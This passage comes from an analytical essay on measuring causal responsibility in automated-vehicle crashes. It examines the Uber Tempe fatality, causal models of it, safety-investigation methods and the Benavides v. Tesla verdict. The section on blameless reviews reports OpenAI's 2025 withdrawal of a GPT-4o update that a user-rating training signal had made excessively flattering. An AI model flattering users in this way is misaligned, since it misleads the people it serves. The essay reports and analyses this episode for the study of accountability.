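| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
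| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle, fully in the car's lane, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow the car gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever its classification of her changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

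Uber had limited how hard the software could brake. If avoiding a collision required more than the permitted force, the software first waited one second. Uber intended the delay to prevent violent stops after false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert her during that second. If the permitted force still could not prevent the collision, the software only slowed the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

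The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

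The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet recorded no interaction. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

Until the autumn of 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record how the software behaved. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. It prohibited operators from using phones, but supervisors seldom reviewed the footage from the cameras that filmed them, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's. Uber knew that operators broke the phone rule, since it had caught 18 of them doing so in the eleven months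 to February 2018. It also knew about jaywalkers, whom its training covered and operators said they met routinely.

### The legal aftermath

Prosecutors treated the company and the operator differently. In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, who reviewed the case in place of prosecutors in Tempe's own Maricopa County, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. The decision on whether to charge the operator went back to Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had still not made it that November, according to Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019). A grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

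Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended their claim before a jury could assign percentages of fault.

### The Munich models

Severin Kacianka and Alexander Pretschner, computer scientists at the Technical University of Munich, have modelled the crash several times, with changing results. They wanted to know who was accountable for it, meaning who should have to explain it and perhaps face sanctions. They did not calculate degrees of responsibility.

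The investigation was still open when Kacianka and Pretschner (2018), in *Understanding and Formalizing Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems*, built their first model, so they filled the gaps with assumptions. The model lists the car's components, the people or companies able to correct each one, and the logs or testimony that each of them holds. They put two questions to it: whether Uber or the safety driver was accountable, and whether it mattered if the lidar worked. (Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.)

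The answer to the first question depended on the definition of accountability. Under a definition from psychology, a component is accountable if somebody might evaluate what it did, so the chassis and the driving software both qualified. A definition from political science, which requires someone who can demand an explanation and impose a sanction, linked the chassis to the driver and the software to Uber. Under a management scheme for identifying who answers for whatever caused an event, Uber was accountable for hitting the pedestrian.

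On the second question, Kacianka and Pretschner considered a version in which only the lidar could have detected Herzberg. Under the definition from political science, the driver was no longer accountable, because she could not have reacted to someone she could not see. The NTSB's evidence contradicts this assumption, because the driver had a clear view of Herzberg from at least 5.6 seconds before impact. The lidar detected Herzberg 5.2 seconds before impact, but the software misinterpreted the data.

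In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) drew the crash as a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects but no equations. One path runs from Uber through the driver to the accident, and another runs from Uber's developers through the disabled emergency braking. They asked whether the accident would have happened if the driver had not started the car. The graph shows that the driver affected the outcome, but separating the driver's influence from the developers' would take more data. Uber was clearly accountable, because a change to Uber would have changed everything that depended on it.

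That result depends heavily on where the graph starts. If a modeller put the state of Arizona above Uber, with the power to stop the tests, a change to Arizona would also change everything below it. The graph also leaves out how the driver behaved, so it would be the same whether she was busy monitoring the system, as Kacianka and colleagues describe her, or looking at her phone, as the NTSB had already found.

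Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, added equations. By then many parties had taken a position. The police had first blamed Herzberg, and Volvo had pointed out that Uber had turned off its braking. The lidar's manufacturer said that its sensor could detect pedestrians but did not decide when to brake. All of these are claims about what would have happened otherwise, which equations can make explicit. The model has seven yes-or-no variables, and its central equation for a car that a human can take over is

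evasive action = software acts OR emergency brake acts OR driver acts

The car hits the pedestrian if Uber, Volvo and the driver all do nothing. Changing either Uber's variable or the driver's to "acts" prevents the collision, so each is a cause. In a design without controls for the driver, the driver can't affect the outcome and so can't be accountable. Kacianka and Pretschner also rule out Volvo, because Uber could override Volvo's brake.

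But the equations do not fit the crash, because a single variable represents Uber's influence on both its own software and Volvo's brake. If the variable is on, Uber disables the brake and its software steers the car to safety. If it is off, the software does nothing, but Volvo's brake is available. Neither setting reproduces what happened in Tempe, where Uber had disabled the brake and its software failed. In the setting that Kacianka and Pretschner use for the crash, Uber's variable is off, so switching on Volvo's brake would have prevented the collision. Volvo therefore counts as a but-for cause, just as the driver does.

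Giving Uber two variables, one for the software and one for the brake, would solve the problem. Kacianka's doctoral dissertation, *Accountability for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), instead assumes that Uber's choice breaks the link between the brake and the car's path. Under this assumption, nothing Volvo did with its brake could have affected the collision. Whether Volvo counts as a cause therefore depends on how the modeller represents Uber's choice.

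### Four failures, four scores of 1

The NTSB's findings are enough to build a small model for calculating degrees of responsibility. The following figures are illustrations and not findings about anyone involved. Each variable is 1 if the event happened:

- H: Herzberg crossed in front of the car.
- O: the operator was not watching the road.
- S: Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path.
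- B: Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking.

Suppose that Herzberg would have lived had any one of these been otherwise. With D for her death, the equation is

D = min(H, O, S, B)

Each part of that assumption has some support. If Herzberg had waited, the car would not have hit her. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In Uber's simulation of the crash with software from September 2018, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash. Volvo's simulation supports the claim about its brake.

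All four events are but-for causes, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1, as in the earlier result for failed safeguards. The operator therefore has a degree of 1, Uber has 1 for each of its two failures, and Herzberg has 1 for her own death.

The scores therefore can't explain why the operator was convicted and Uber was not. They also don't reflect that she broke a rule she knew, or that Uber had caught other operators breaking it. A degree of blame could include what each party should have expected, but the equation for D includes none of this.

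Even the score for switching off the brake depends on how the modeller describes the outcome. If the outcome is the collision, and Volvo's 20 variations are equally likely, switching off the brake has a 17 in 20 chance of being a cause, so its expected degree of responsibility is 0.85. If the outcome is Herzberg's death, the figure is close to 1, because in the other three variations the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph, which people usually survive. Both figures may be too high, since Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

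### One company failure or two

In the four-failure model, the operator's inattention is taken as given. A lawyer for the operator would ask what caused it. The NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that rarely fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Perhaps anyone working alone and unsupervised in that seat would have stopped watching the road, even without a phone. A lawyer for Uber might answer that this operator would have watched her show under any working conditions.

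Suppose both lawyers are right, although the NTSB found neither claim to be true. The phone (P) and the working conditions (C) were then each enough to produce the inattention, and the equation becomes

D = min(H, S, B, max(P, C))

The operator's phone use now makes a difference only if the working conditions also change. With one other change needed, her degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/2.

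The modeller could also record the working conditions as two separate failures: Uber removed the second operator, and nobody reviewed the camera footage. If either failure alone would have been enough to produce the inattention, both have to be undone before the crash depends on the operator's phone use. Her degree of responsibility then falls to 1/3, although her conduct is the same in all three models.

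The table compares these results with the Shapley value, which divides the whole harm among the failures. Uber's figure is the sum across all its failures.

| What was enough to produce the inattention | Operator's degree | Operator's Shapley value | Uber's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone only | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The phone or the working conditions | 1/2 | 1/20 | 13/20 |
| The phone, the missing second operator or the unreviewed footage | 1/3 | 1/60 | 2/3 |

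The Shapley value is even more sensitive to the change. The phone adds to the harm only in orderings where it comes after Herzberg's crossing, the software failure and the disabled brake, but before anything else that would have produced the inattention. Few orderings meet both conditions, so the operator's share of the harm falls from a quarter in the first model to less than 2% in the third.

The drop to 1/3 also requires Uber's two failures to be independent. If both resulted from the same decision to put speed before safety, reversing that one decision would undo both, and the operator's degree would return to 1/2. The NTSB's account fits this version better, since it traces Uber's failures to an inadequate safety culture. But "safety culture" is a broad variable, and it is harder to say exactly what would have happened with a better culture than with a second person in the car.

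Uber can lower its own scores in the same way. The software had at least two flaws: it discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, and it did not account for people crossing away from crosswalks. If either flaw alone was enough to spoil the prediction, each has a degree of 1/2, whereas the single variable S had a degree of 1. Uber's simulation cannot show whether either was enough, because it tested a whole new version of the software rather than each correction separately.

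### Regulators, road designers and other omissions

So far the model includes only the people and the company directly involved. But Herzberg might also have lived if others had acted, and a causal model can include their omissions.

Arizona did not require companies to apply for permission to test a self-driving car with an operator inside, or to explain how they would keep that operator attentive. Pennsylvania's guidance, published four months after the crash, calls for either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one when a company tests at more than 25 mph. If a similar rule in Arizona would have put an attentive second person in the car, the state's inaction was a but-for cause of the crash, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Arizona had the power to intervene, since its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

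A similar argument applies to the federal road safety regulator, which only invited companies to submit safety reports, and to Volvo, which had enabled Uber to design a car that switched off the factory braking.

The case against the road designers is weaker. After the crash, the city of Tempe replaced the brick path with rocks that are hard to walk on. If the city had done so earlier, Herzberg might have crossed elsewhere. But the NTSB could not determine how she had reached the median, so there is little evidence that the path affected where she crossed.

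Uber's Tempe centre, which had 16 supervisors, also shows how many omissions can count as causes. If the operator had watched shows on earlier shifts, and any supervisor who reviewed the footage would have stopped her, then each supervisor's failure to review it was a but-for cause of Herzberg's death, with a degree of responsibility of 1. Halpern's example of the hundred doctors raises the same problem, and his solution is to count only departures from what is normal. If checking this operator was one supervisor's job, only that supervisor's omission remains a cause.

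The same solution gives no clear answer for Arizona. In June 2019, 21 states still had no rules on testing self-driving cars. If "normal" means what states usually did, Arizona's inaction was normal and drops out of the model. If it means what a state ought to do before allowing experimental cars on public roads, the inaction remains a cause with a degree of 1. The NTSB criticised Arizona by the second standard, but someone who thinks states should leave testing to companies would reject both that standard and the score.

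Halpern accepts that the result depends on the model, and thinks the two sides in a dispute should argue over which variables to include, what the equations should be and what counts as normal. Once they agree on those, they can calculate the degree of responsibility. Kacianka and colleagues similarly call modelling "highly subjective" but value causal models because others can see and challenge the assumptions.

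Evidence from Tempe can settle part of that argument. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who stood in the road with a bicycle, wearing dark clothes like Herzberg's. The driver could see the colleague from 637 feet before the point of impact, which supports the claim that an attentive operator would have noticed Herzberg. Braking tests on the same road showed how quickly the car could have stopped. But the operator's score depends on whether the missing second operator and the unreviewed footage should count as one failure or two, which no test can settle.

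## How safety investigators explain the same crash

The NTSB investigated the Tempe crash under a rule against assigning blame, but in its conclusions it ranked the operator, Uber, Elaine Herzberg and the state of Arizona. Safety researchers have since explained the crash with their own methods, none of which measures anyone's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Why investigators avoid blame

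Federal regulations describe NTSB investigations as fact-finding proceedings that have no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's rights or liabilities. The current wording, which FindLaw's *Nature of investigation* reproduces, adds "blame" to what the investigations do not determine.

A federal statute also keeps the agency's reports out of civil suits for damages. If Herzberg's husband and daughter had sued Uber instead of settling, they could not have shown a jury the Board's conclusions about the company. The ban does not cover criminal trials, and lawyers may still use the investigators' factual records, such as measurements and logs. *Testimony of Board Employees* (2012), a separate set of rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, governs what the agency's staff may say as witnesses.

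The usual argument for these protections is that people who fear blame disclose less, and those who know most about a failure often have the most to lose by describing it. In the Tempe investigation, Volvo, Uber's self-driving unit and Arizona's transport department were all formal parties, which means they gave investigators technical help. The form that NTSB parties sign forbids them to withhold anything relevant, but a company that expected to be penalised for its answers would have a reason to keep them short. The same reasoning applies inside organisations. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety leadership guide* tells leaders to make staff confident enough to speak up "rather than fearing blame".

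The psychologist James Reason (1997) thought that blame persists because it is comforting. He argued that familiar responses, such as "blame and train" or writing another procedure, may leave a system no safer but reduce anxiety because the organisation is seen to be doing something.

The Tempe crash only partly supports this argument. The operator's account conflicted with the logs, but the no-blame rule had given her little reason to be candid, since the police were investigating her too. The investigators didn't need her candour anyway, because a camera had filmed her. But they couldn't learn from the car's logs why Uber had removed the second operator or how often supervisors watched the footage, so they depended on the company for that information.

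### How the probable cause ranks the parties

The NTSB ends an investigation with a statement of probable cause. In Tempe, it cited the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It then listed three contributing factors, all at Uber: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. The Board attributed all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed two "further factors": Herzberg's crossing while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

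The table sets this order beside the degrees of responsibility from the earlier illustrative models and the number of recommendations that each party received.

| Party | Place in the Board's statement | Illustrative degree | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Probable cause | 1 | 0 |
| Uber | Contributing factors | 1 for each failure | 1 |
| Herzberg | Further factor | 1 | 0 |
| Arizona | Further factor | 1, if a rule would have prevented the crash | 2 |
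| Federal road safety regulator | Not named | 1, on the same assumption | 2 |

A sixth recommendation asked an association of state vehicle authorities to tell other states about the crash.

Causal dependence alone cannot explain the Board's ordering, because the degrees of responsibility are all the same. The ordering also doesn't follow from how close each failure was to the impact, or from who broke a rule. Herzberg was crossing at the moment of the collision, and the Board found that she had violated Arizona law, yet it placed her after Uber's managers, who had made their decisions months before.

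The order is also hard to reconcile with the Board's own finding that Uber's safety culture created conditions that contributed to the operator's distraction. The chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the conduct of the operator and the software "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019). In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019), he describes the collision as "the last link of a long chain" of Uber's actions and decisions. An analysis on Visual Expert calls the Board's conclusions "highly surprising", since the Board accepted that people lose concentration when they monitor reliable automation.

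Perhaps "probable cause" meant only the last cause in the sequence. But a reader who takes it as a ranking of blame will blame the operator more than the company, as the prosecutors did. Green's *Death By Uber 1* highlights the contrast between the legal outcomes for the two.

The Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, came close to assigning blame openly in a concurring statement, which called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He saw automation complacency in Uber's managers as well as in the operator, because the managers had removed the second person from the car when testing seemed to be going well. He also held Herzberg partly responsible for her own safety, while acknowledging that some would call this victim-blaming. These claims concern what people could have foreseen and should have done, so they count toward a degree of blame rather than a degree of responsibility.

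### A crash as a failure of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method called CAST (Causal Analysis using Systems Theory). It is based on the accident model in Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), which treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system, from lawmakers down to the person at the wheel, sets limits on the level below and relies on feedback about whether those limits hold. An accident happens when limits are missing, nobody enforces them, or the feedback is absent or wrong.

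In a CAST analysis, an investigator draws these levels and identifies the limits that should have prevented the accident. The investigator then looks for the control or feedback that failed at each level, asks why people's decisions made sense to them at the time, and proposes remedies.

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues applied CAST and seven other methods to the Tempe crash to see which would suit a British agency for investigating road collisions. Their CAST analysis found failures at every level. There were no international standards for safe vehicle automation, and Volvo had let Uber disable its braking. Governments had no rules for testing, and the city had built a path that looked like a crossing. Uber's training did not stop operators from using their phones, and the car gave the operator no warning.

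Stanton and colleagues concluded that the failures mainly concerned control, not feedback, but they worked from news coverage and the NTSB's short preliminary report. The unreviewed camera footage described in the final report counts as a feedback failure under CAST. Stanton and colleagues also treated the road as unlit, whereas the final report describes street lighting.

Assigning degrees of responsibility would mean testing whether the crash depended on each factor, which CAST does not require. The missing international standards and the disabled brake appear in the same diagram, but only the brake has a simulation showing that the crash depended on it. To score the missing standards, a modeller would have to say what those standards would have required and whether Uber would have complied.

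The responsibility calculation would leave out the feedback loops. Each uneventful trip gave the operator less reason to watch the road, and each time she looked away without consequence, doing so seemed safer. The causal models behind these scores exclude loops, so to represent this process a modeller would need separate variables for each of her 73 trips and an equation for how her trust grew from one trip to the next.

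Uber's managers went through a slower version of the same process. Safety researchers call this drift, the gradual movement of an organisation from safe to unsafe practice. Engineers' methods also have trouble representing it. Stanton and colleagues preferred AcciMap, which links decisions across the levels of a system, and used it to connect 39 decisions, actions and events in Tempe, but found that it could not represent drift either. Some CAST analysts add causal loop diagrams to show drift.

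These methods also do not clearly solve the problem of modellers who disagree. For most of the eight methods, Stanton and colleagues found little evidence on whether different analysts reach the same results. In AcciMap, the analyst decides which actors to include, just as a causal modeller chooses the variables.

### Why-Because Analysis

The computer scientist Peter Ladkin and colleagues at Bielefeld University developed Why-Because Analysis in the 1990s. It is the closest of the investigators' methods to the formal measures because it relies on an explicit counterfactual test. The analyst works backwards from the accident, asking why it happened and then asking the same about each cause. The analyst draws an arrow from an earlier event or condition to a later one only if the later one would not have occurred without it.

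After identifying the factors behind an event, the analyst checks whether together they were enough to produce it. If they were not, the analysis is missing at least one factor.

Suppose an analyst lists three factors behind the Tempe collision: Herzberg was crossing, the operator was not watching, and Uber's software failed to predict Herzberg's path. Each passes the counterfactual test. But the three were not enough together, because the car would probably have avoided her if Volvo's emergency braking had been switched on, so the analyst has to add the disabled emergency braking to the list. Without this check, an analyst who forgot the braking could calculate a degree of 1 for each of the other three factors, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

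The formal measures handle overdetermination better than the graph does. If the phone and the working conditions were each enough to distract the operator, neither was necessary, so the graph has no arrow from either one and leaves her distraction unexplained. The analyst can repair the graph by combining them into a single factor, "phone or working conditions", but then the graph no longer separates the operator's responsibility from Uber's. Chockler and Halpern's formula keeps the two factors separate and scores each one.

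Stanton and colleagues ran into a similar problem with a fault tree, a diagram in which an AND gate means that an event needed all of its inputs and an OR gate means that any one was enough. They used only AND gates because the tree represented a real event. If the tree is read as a set of equations, the small sign on the median and the operator's phone were both necessary, and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. But a real event can have two causes that were each sufficient, so its tree may still need OR gates.

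Why-Because Analysis would lose little by adding a degree of responsibility, since its graphs also exclude loops. The main loss would come if analysts relied on the number instead of checking for missing factors. The method can also explain events in which nobody was hurt. *Investigation and Reporting of Accidents 2002* (Johnson, 2002) includes a study in which Jens Braband and Bernd Brehmke applied its graphs to railway near misses.

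### Roles and the operator as a liability sink

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *What's my role?*, start from what each party was supposed to do. They draw a diagram of the actors, their tasks and what those tasks produce, such as a collision warning. They then use a list of prompts to check whether each task was missing, late or only partly done, and whether it went to the wrong actor or to one who already had too much to do.

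For the Tempe crash, this kind of explanation gives a sequence of failures that increased the burden on the operator. Uber's insufficient risk analysis affected how the driving software performed. The software then warned the operator too late, so she had to make up for others' mistakes.

Ryan and colleagues also list who had a legal duty, who contributed causally and who was held liable. The operator had a duty, contributed to the crash and pleaded guilty. Uber contributed through weak monitoring, poor risk analysis, a disabled brake and a lack of safety culture. But Ryan and colleagues identified no specific legal duty behind these failures, and no court tested Uber's liability for them. They see the settlement as a missed opportunity to find out how civil liability applies to such systems. They worry that the operator becomes a "liability sink" for system behaviour that she did not create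 and may not have understood.

Their table records causal contribution only as present or absent, and they would like a richer model. A degree of responsibility could provide one, but in the four-failure model it would just replace every "yes" with a 1. It would help their case only if the working conditions were also enough to distract the operator, which the NTSB did not establish.

A degree of responsibility would also leave out pressure on staff, because it is the same whether people act freely or under pressure. Ryan and colleagues hold Uber morally responsible for its safety culture but treat its poor risk analysis only as a cause of the crash. They reason that the organisation feared for its survival and discouraged staff from raising safety concerns, so the failure may not have been voluntary.

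However, their own treatment of pressure is open to objection, because the diagram shows Uber as a single actor even though the company put much of this pressure on its staff. Such pressure may excuse an engineer who kept quiet, but it hardly excuses the company.

### Twenty-four sources of risk

Carl Macrae, who studies organisational risk at the University of Nottingham, examined the public reports on the crash to find lessons for other autonomous systems. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, his analysis, published in 2022, lists 24 sources of risk in five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew and how they learned) and cultural.

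Ryan and colleagues relay several of the safety investigators' explanations for the crash. Uber's staff were under pressure to deliver a working system, and they had so much driving data to review that they were late to learn from it. The company's limits on the software favoured normal driving over safety, and the company relied on operators to stay alert through long periods of monitoring.

These are mostly conditions that make failures more likely, and such a condition may not have contributed to a particular crash. Slow learning was a cause of Herzberg's death only if a faster review would have exposed the software's flaws before 18 March 2018 and Uber would have fixed them in time. To calculate a degree of responsibility, a modeller would have to defend that claim.

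But a modeller who kept only the conditions that passed this test might discard some that would cause the next accident. Uber's slow learning matters for prevention even if faster learning would not have saved Herzberg. Few other AI incidents could support either kind of analysis because, according to *From Incidents to Insights*, most entries in the AI Incident Database have no official investigation.

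### Blameless reviews in software

Software companies have adopted a similar approach. In a blameless review, often called a postmortem, engineers describe what they did before a failure and what they knew at the time, with the assurance that they won't be punished for it. Reviewers assume that people acted sensibly on the information they had, and look for ways to change the system. John Allspaw, then an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the idea in 2012, and Google later included it in its published guidance on running reliable services.

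OpenAI published a review in this style in May 2025. The previous month, it had released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests and trials with users gave good results, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the model anyway. OpenAI called that decision wrong, named no individual and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases.

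Suppose the update would not have reached users if OpenAI had left out the new signal, tested for flattery or listened to its testers. Each of these three failures then has a degree of responsibility of 1, as in Tempe, so the measure again does not distinguish between them. OpenAI wrote only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. It did not say whether leaving out any one change would have prevented it. The company could investigate this by retraining the model without one change at a time, whereas nobody can rerun the Tempe crash with a different operator.

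A degree of responsibility would leave out why the release looked reasonable, which a blameless review is designed to preserve. The good trial results would affect the degree of blame but not the degree of responsibility. Measuring blame would also require an estimate of how seriously OpenAI should have taken its testers' doubts.

### Whether blamelessness shields organisations

A company that reviews its own failure decides which mistakes to mention. If it writes only that "we" made them, no individual has to answer for them. Ryan and colleagues connect this to the "problem of many hands," where it is hard to say who is responsible for a decision because many people contributed to it, and some avoid blame while others take too much. They also cite an argument that developers can use the inevitability of bugs in machine learning as an excuse.

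Independent investigations can protect organisations too. The ban on using NTSB reports in civil suits mostly helps parties worth suing, such as Uber, and did not help the operator, whose main risk was prosecution.

Defenders of no-blame inquiries reply that assigning blame is a job for courts, which can gather their own evidence. Many also favour a "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes but not those who act recklessly. Investigators who look beyond individuals often examine the organisation. *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter of the safety textbook *Behind Human Error*, says accidents result from several factors, "each necessary and only jointly sufficient". In such cases, every factor has a degree of responsibility of 1, so the formal measure also gives investigators no reason to stop at the person nearest the harm.

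The aftermath of the Tempe crash supports both sides. Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on, though it was also under pressure from prosecutors and the public. Pennsylvania officials told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced their new guidance, and by November 2019 every company testing in the state had two operators in each car. Arizona had not changed its testing requirements by then, and another company could still test there as Uber had. The NTSB could not force the state to act because it can only make recommendations.

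## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury's percentages and the law of causation

Because Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family, no jury divided the fault for her death. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami divided the fault for a similar crash, assigning 67% to a distracted driver and 33% to Tesla, which had built the car and its Autopilot software. Those percentages look much like the output of a formal measure, so the jury's division of responsibility can be compared with a calculated one.

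### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a poorly lit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, which it limited to 45 mph there. McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph, then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign, crossed a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, had stopped to look at the stars and were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed her and seriously injured him.

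Tesla developed Autopilot and put it into service by selling the car with it. McGee was the user. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling, sets out the facts that both sides accepted. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not sound a warning or brake. McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about eleven seconds at 62 mph.

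McGee knew that Autopilot did not stop at stop signs and that he was responsible for driving safely. But he thought of it as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and switched it on again. On the trip that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning chime away from a second. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

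### The two accounts of the crash

The plaintiffs, Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate, said Autopilot had three design defects. Drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, although the owner's manual said its steering function was only for highways and other limited-access roads. Autopilot checked drivers' attention by sensing their hands on the steering wheel, when a camera could have watched their eyes. And it did not warn or brake for obstacles the car had detected. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that its marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system too much.

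All of this is consistent with McGee also being at fault. Industrial Equipment News' *Jury Orders Tesla to Pay More than $240 Million in Autopilot* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer acknowledged McGee's negligence but said Tesla had allowed drivers to act recklessly. In 2017, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems like Autopilot to suitable roads and find better ways to monitor drivers' attention, but Tesla did not reply.

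Tesla blamed "a distracted driver" in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). Tesla (2025) gave a fuller account in its motion asking the judge to overturn the verdict. It said McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control's braking. It also said his hands had been on the wheel for the last twenty seconds, so there was no reason for the monitoring system to issue a warning. Tesla added that it had tested top-rated 2019 cars from other makers and that none could have avoided the crash.

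Tesla said the car detected the Tahoe in a "shadow mode", which gathered data for future features and was not connected to the brakes. If that is right, a causal model of the crash should have no arrow from "the car detected the Tahoe" to "the car braked". The variable to test is Tesla's decision not to connect detection to the brakes. Tesla defended that decision by arguing that cars that brake for objects outside their lane would also brake for hazards that did not exist.

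### The verdict and the appeal

The jury found that a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were each a legal cause of the harm, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025). The jury set compensatory damages at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share of that $129 million is about $42.6 million. McGee had already settled and was not a defendant, but Florida juries may assign fault to people outside the lawsuit.

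The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which the percentages do not reduce. To award them, it had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which means conduct so reckless that it shows conscious disregard for people's safety.

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, concluding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*), and several business groups did the same. The appeal was still pending in August, according to a U.S. Chamber of Commerce case page (2026).

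The business groups' main argument is that liability would discourage innovation. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) warns that carmakers will abandon safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for omitting others. That argument depends on Autopilot having made the car safer than it would have been without it. The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot made drivers like McGee less attentive, so a car without it might have been safer on that road.

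### But-for cause and substantial factor

Before a jury can divide fault, it has to decide whose conduct was a legal cause. In Florida, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defect. Mary Cummings, an automation expert who testified for the plaintiffs, thought McGee had reached for his phone because he trusted the car to handle the driving. But she conceded that it would be speculative to say he would have left the phone alone without Autopilot.

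Judge Bloom let the jury decide, because the plaintiffs had to show only that causation was more likely than not. Under that standard, jurors who think there is a 60% chance that the defect made the difference should find causation fully proved, while jurors who think the chance is 50% should find it unproved. Chockler and Halpern's approach would keep the uncertainty, giving the defect an expected degree of responsibility of 0.6 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

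Courts added the idea of a "substantial factor" to deal with overdetermination. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire started by a railway merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. If either fire would have been enough, neither was a but-for cause, so the court asked whether the railway's fire was a material or substantial element in the damage. Courts have since used the phrase in ordinary cases too, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida used it alongside the but-for test in its Tesla ruling.

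Courts attach no number to "substantial", although the word suggests a degree. Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Judge Bloom replied that an injury can have several legal causes and that a cause need not be the main one. A 33% share is therefore consistent with liability, and a much smaller share could be too, in principle.

### The NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more exact replacement in 1985, developing an idea of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his test, a condition is a cause if it was a Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set of conditions that were actually present. One of the merged fires, together with the dry wood and the wind, was sufficient to burn the property. The wood and wind would not have been sufficient without that fire, so the fire was a cause. The same is true of the other fire.

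In the Card Sound Road crash, the sufficient set includes McGee's inattention, the car's speed, the Tahoe's position and, if the plaintiffs were right, the defect. If Tesla was right, the other conditions were sufficient without the defect. The defect would then pass the test only if it belonged to another sufficient set, such as one in which misplaced trust in Autopilot was enough by itself to make McGee look away.

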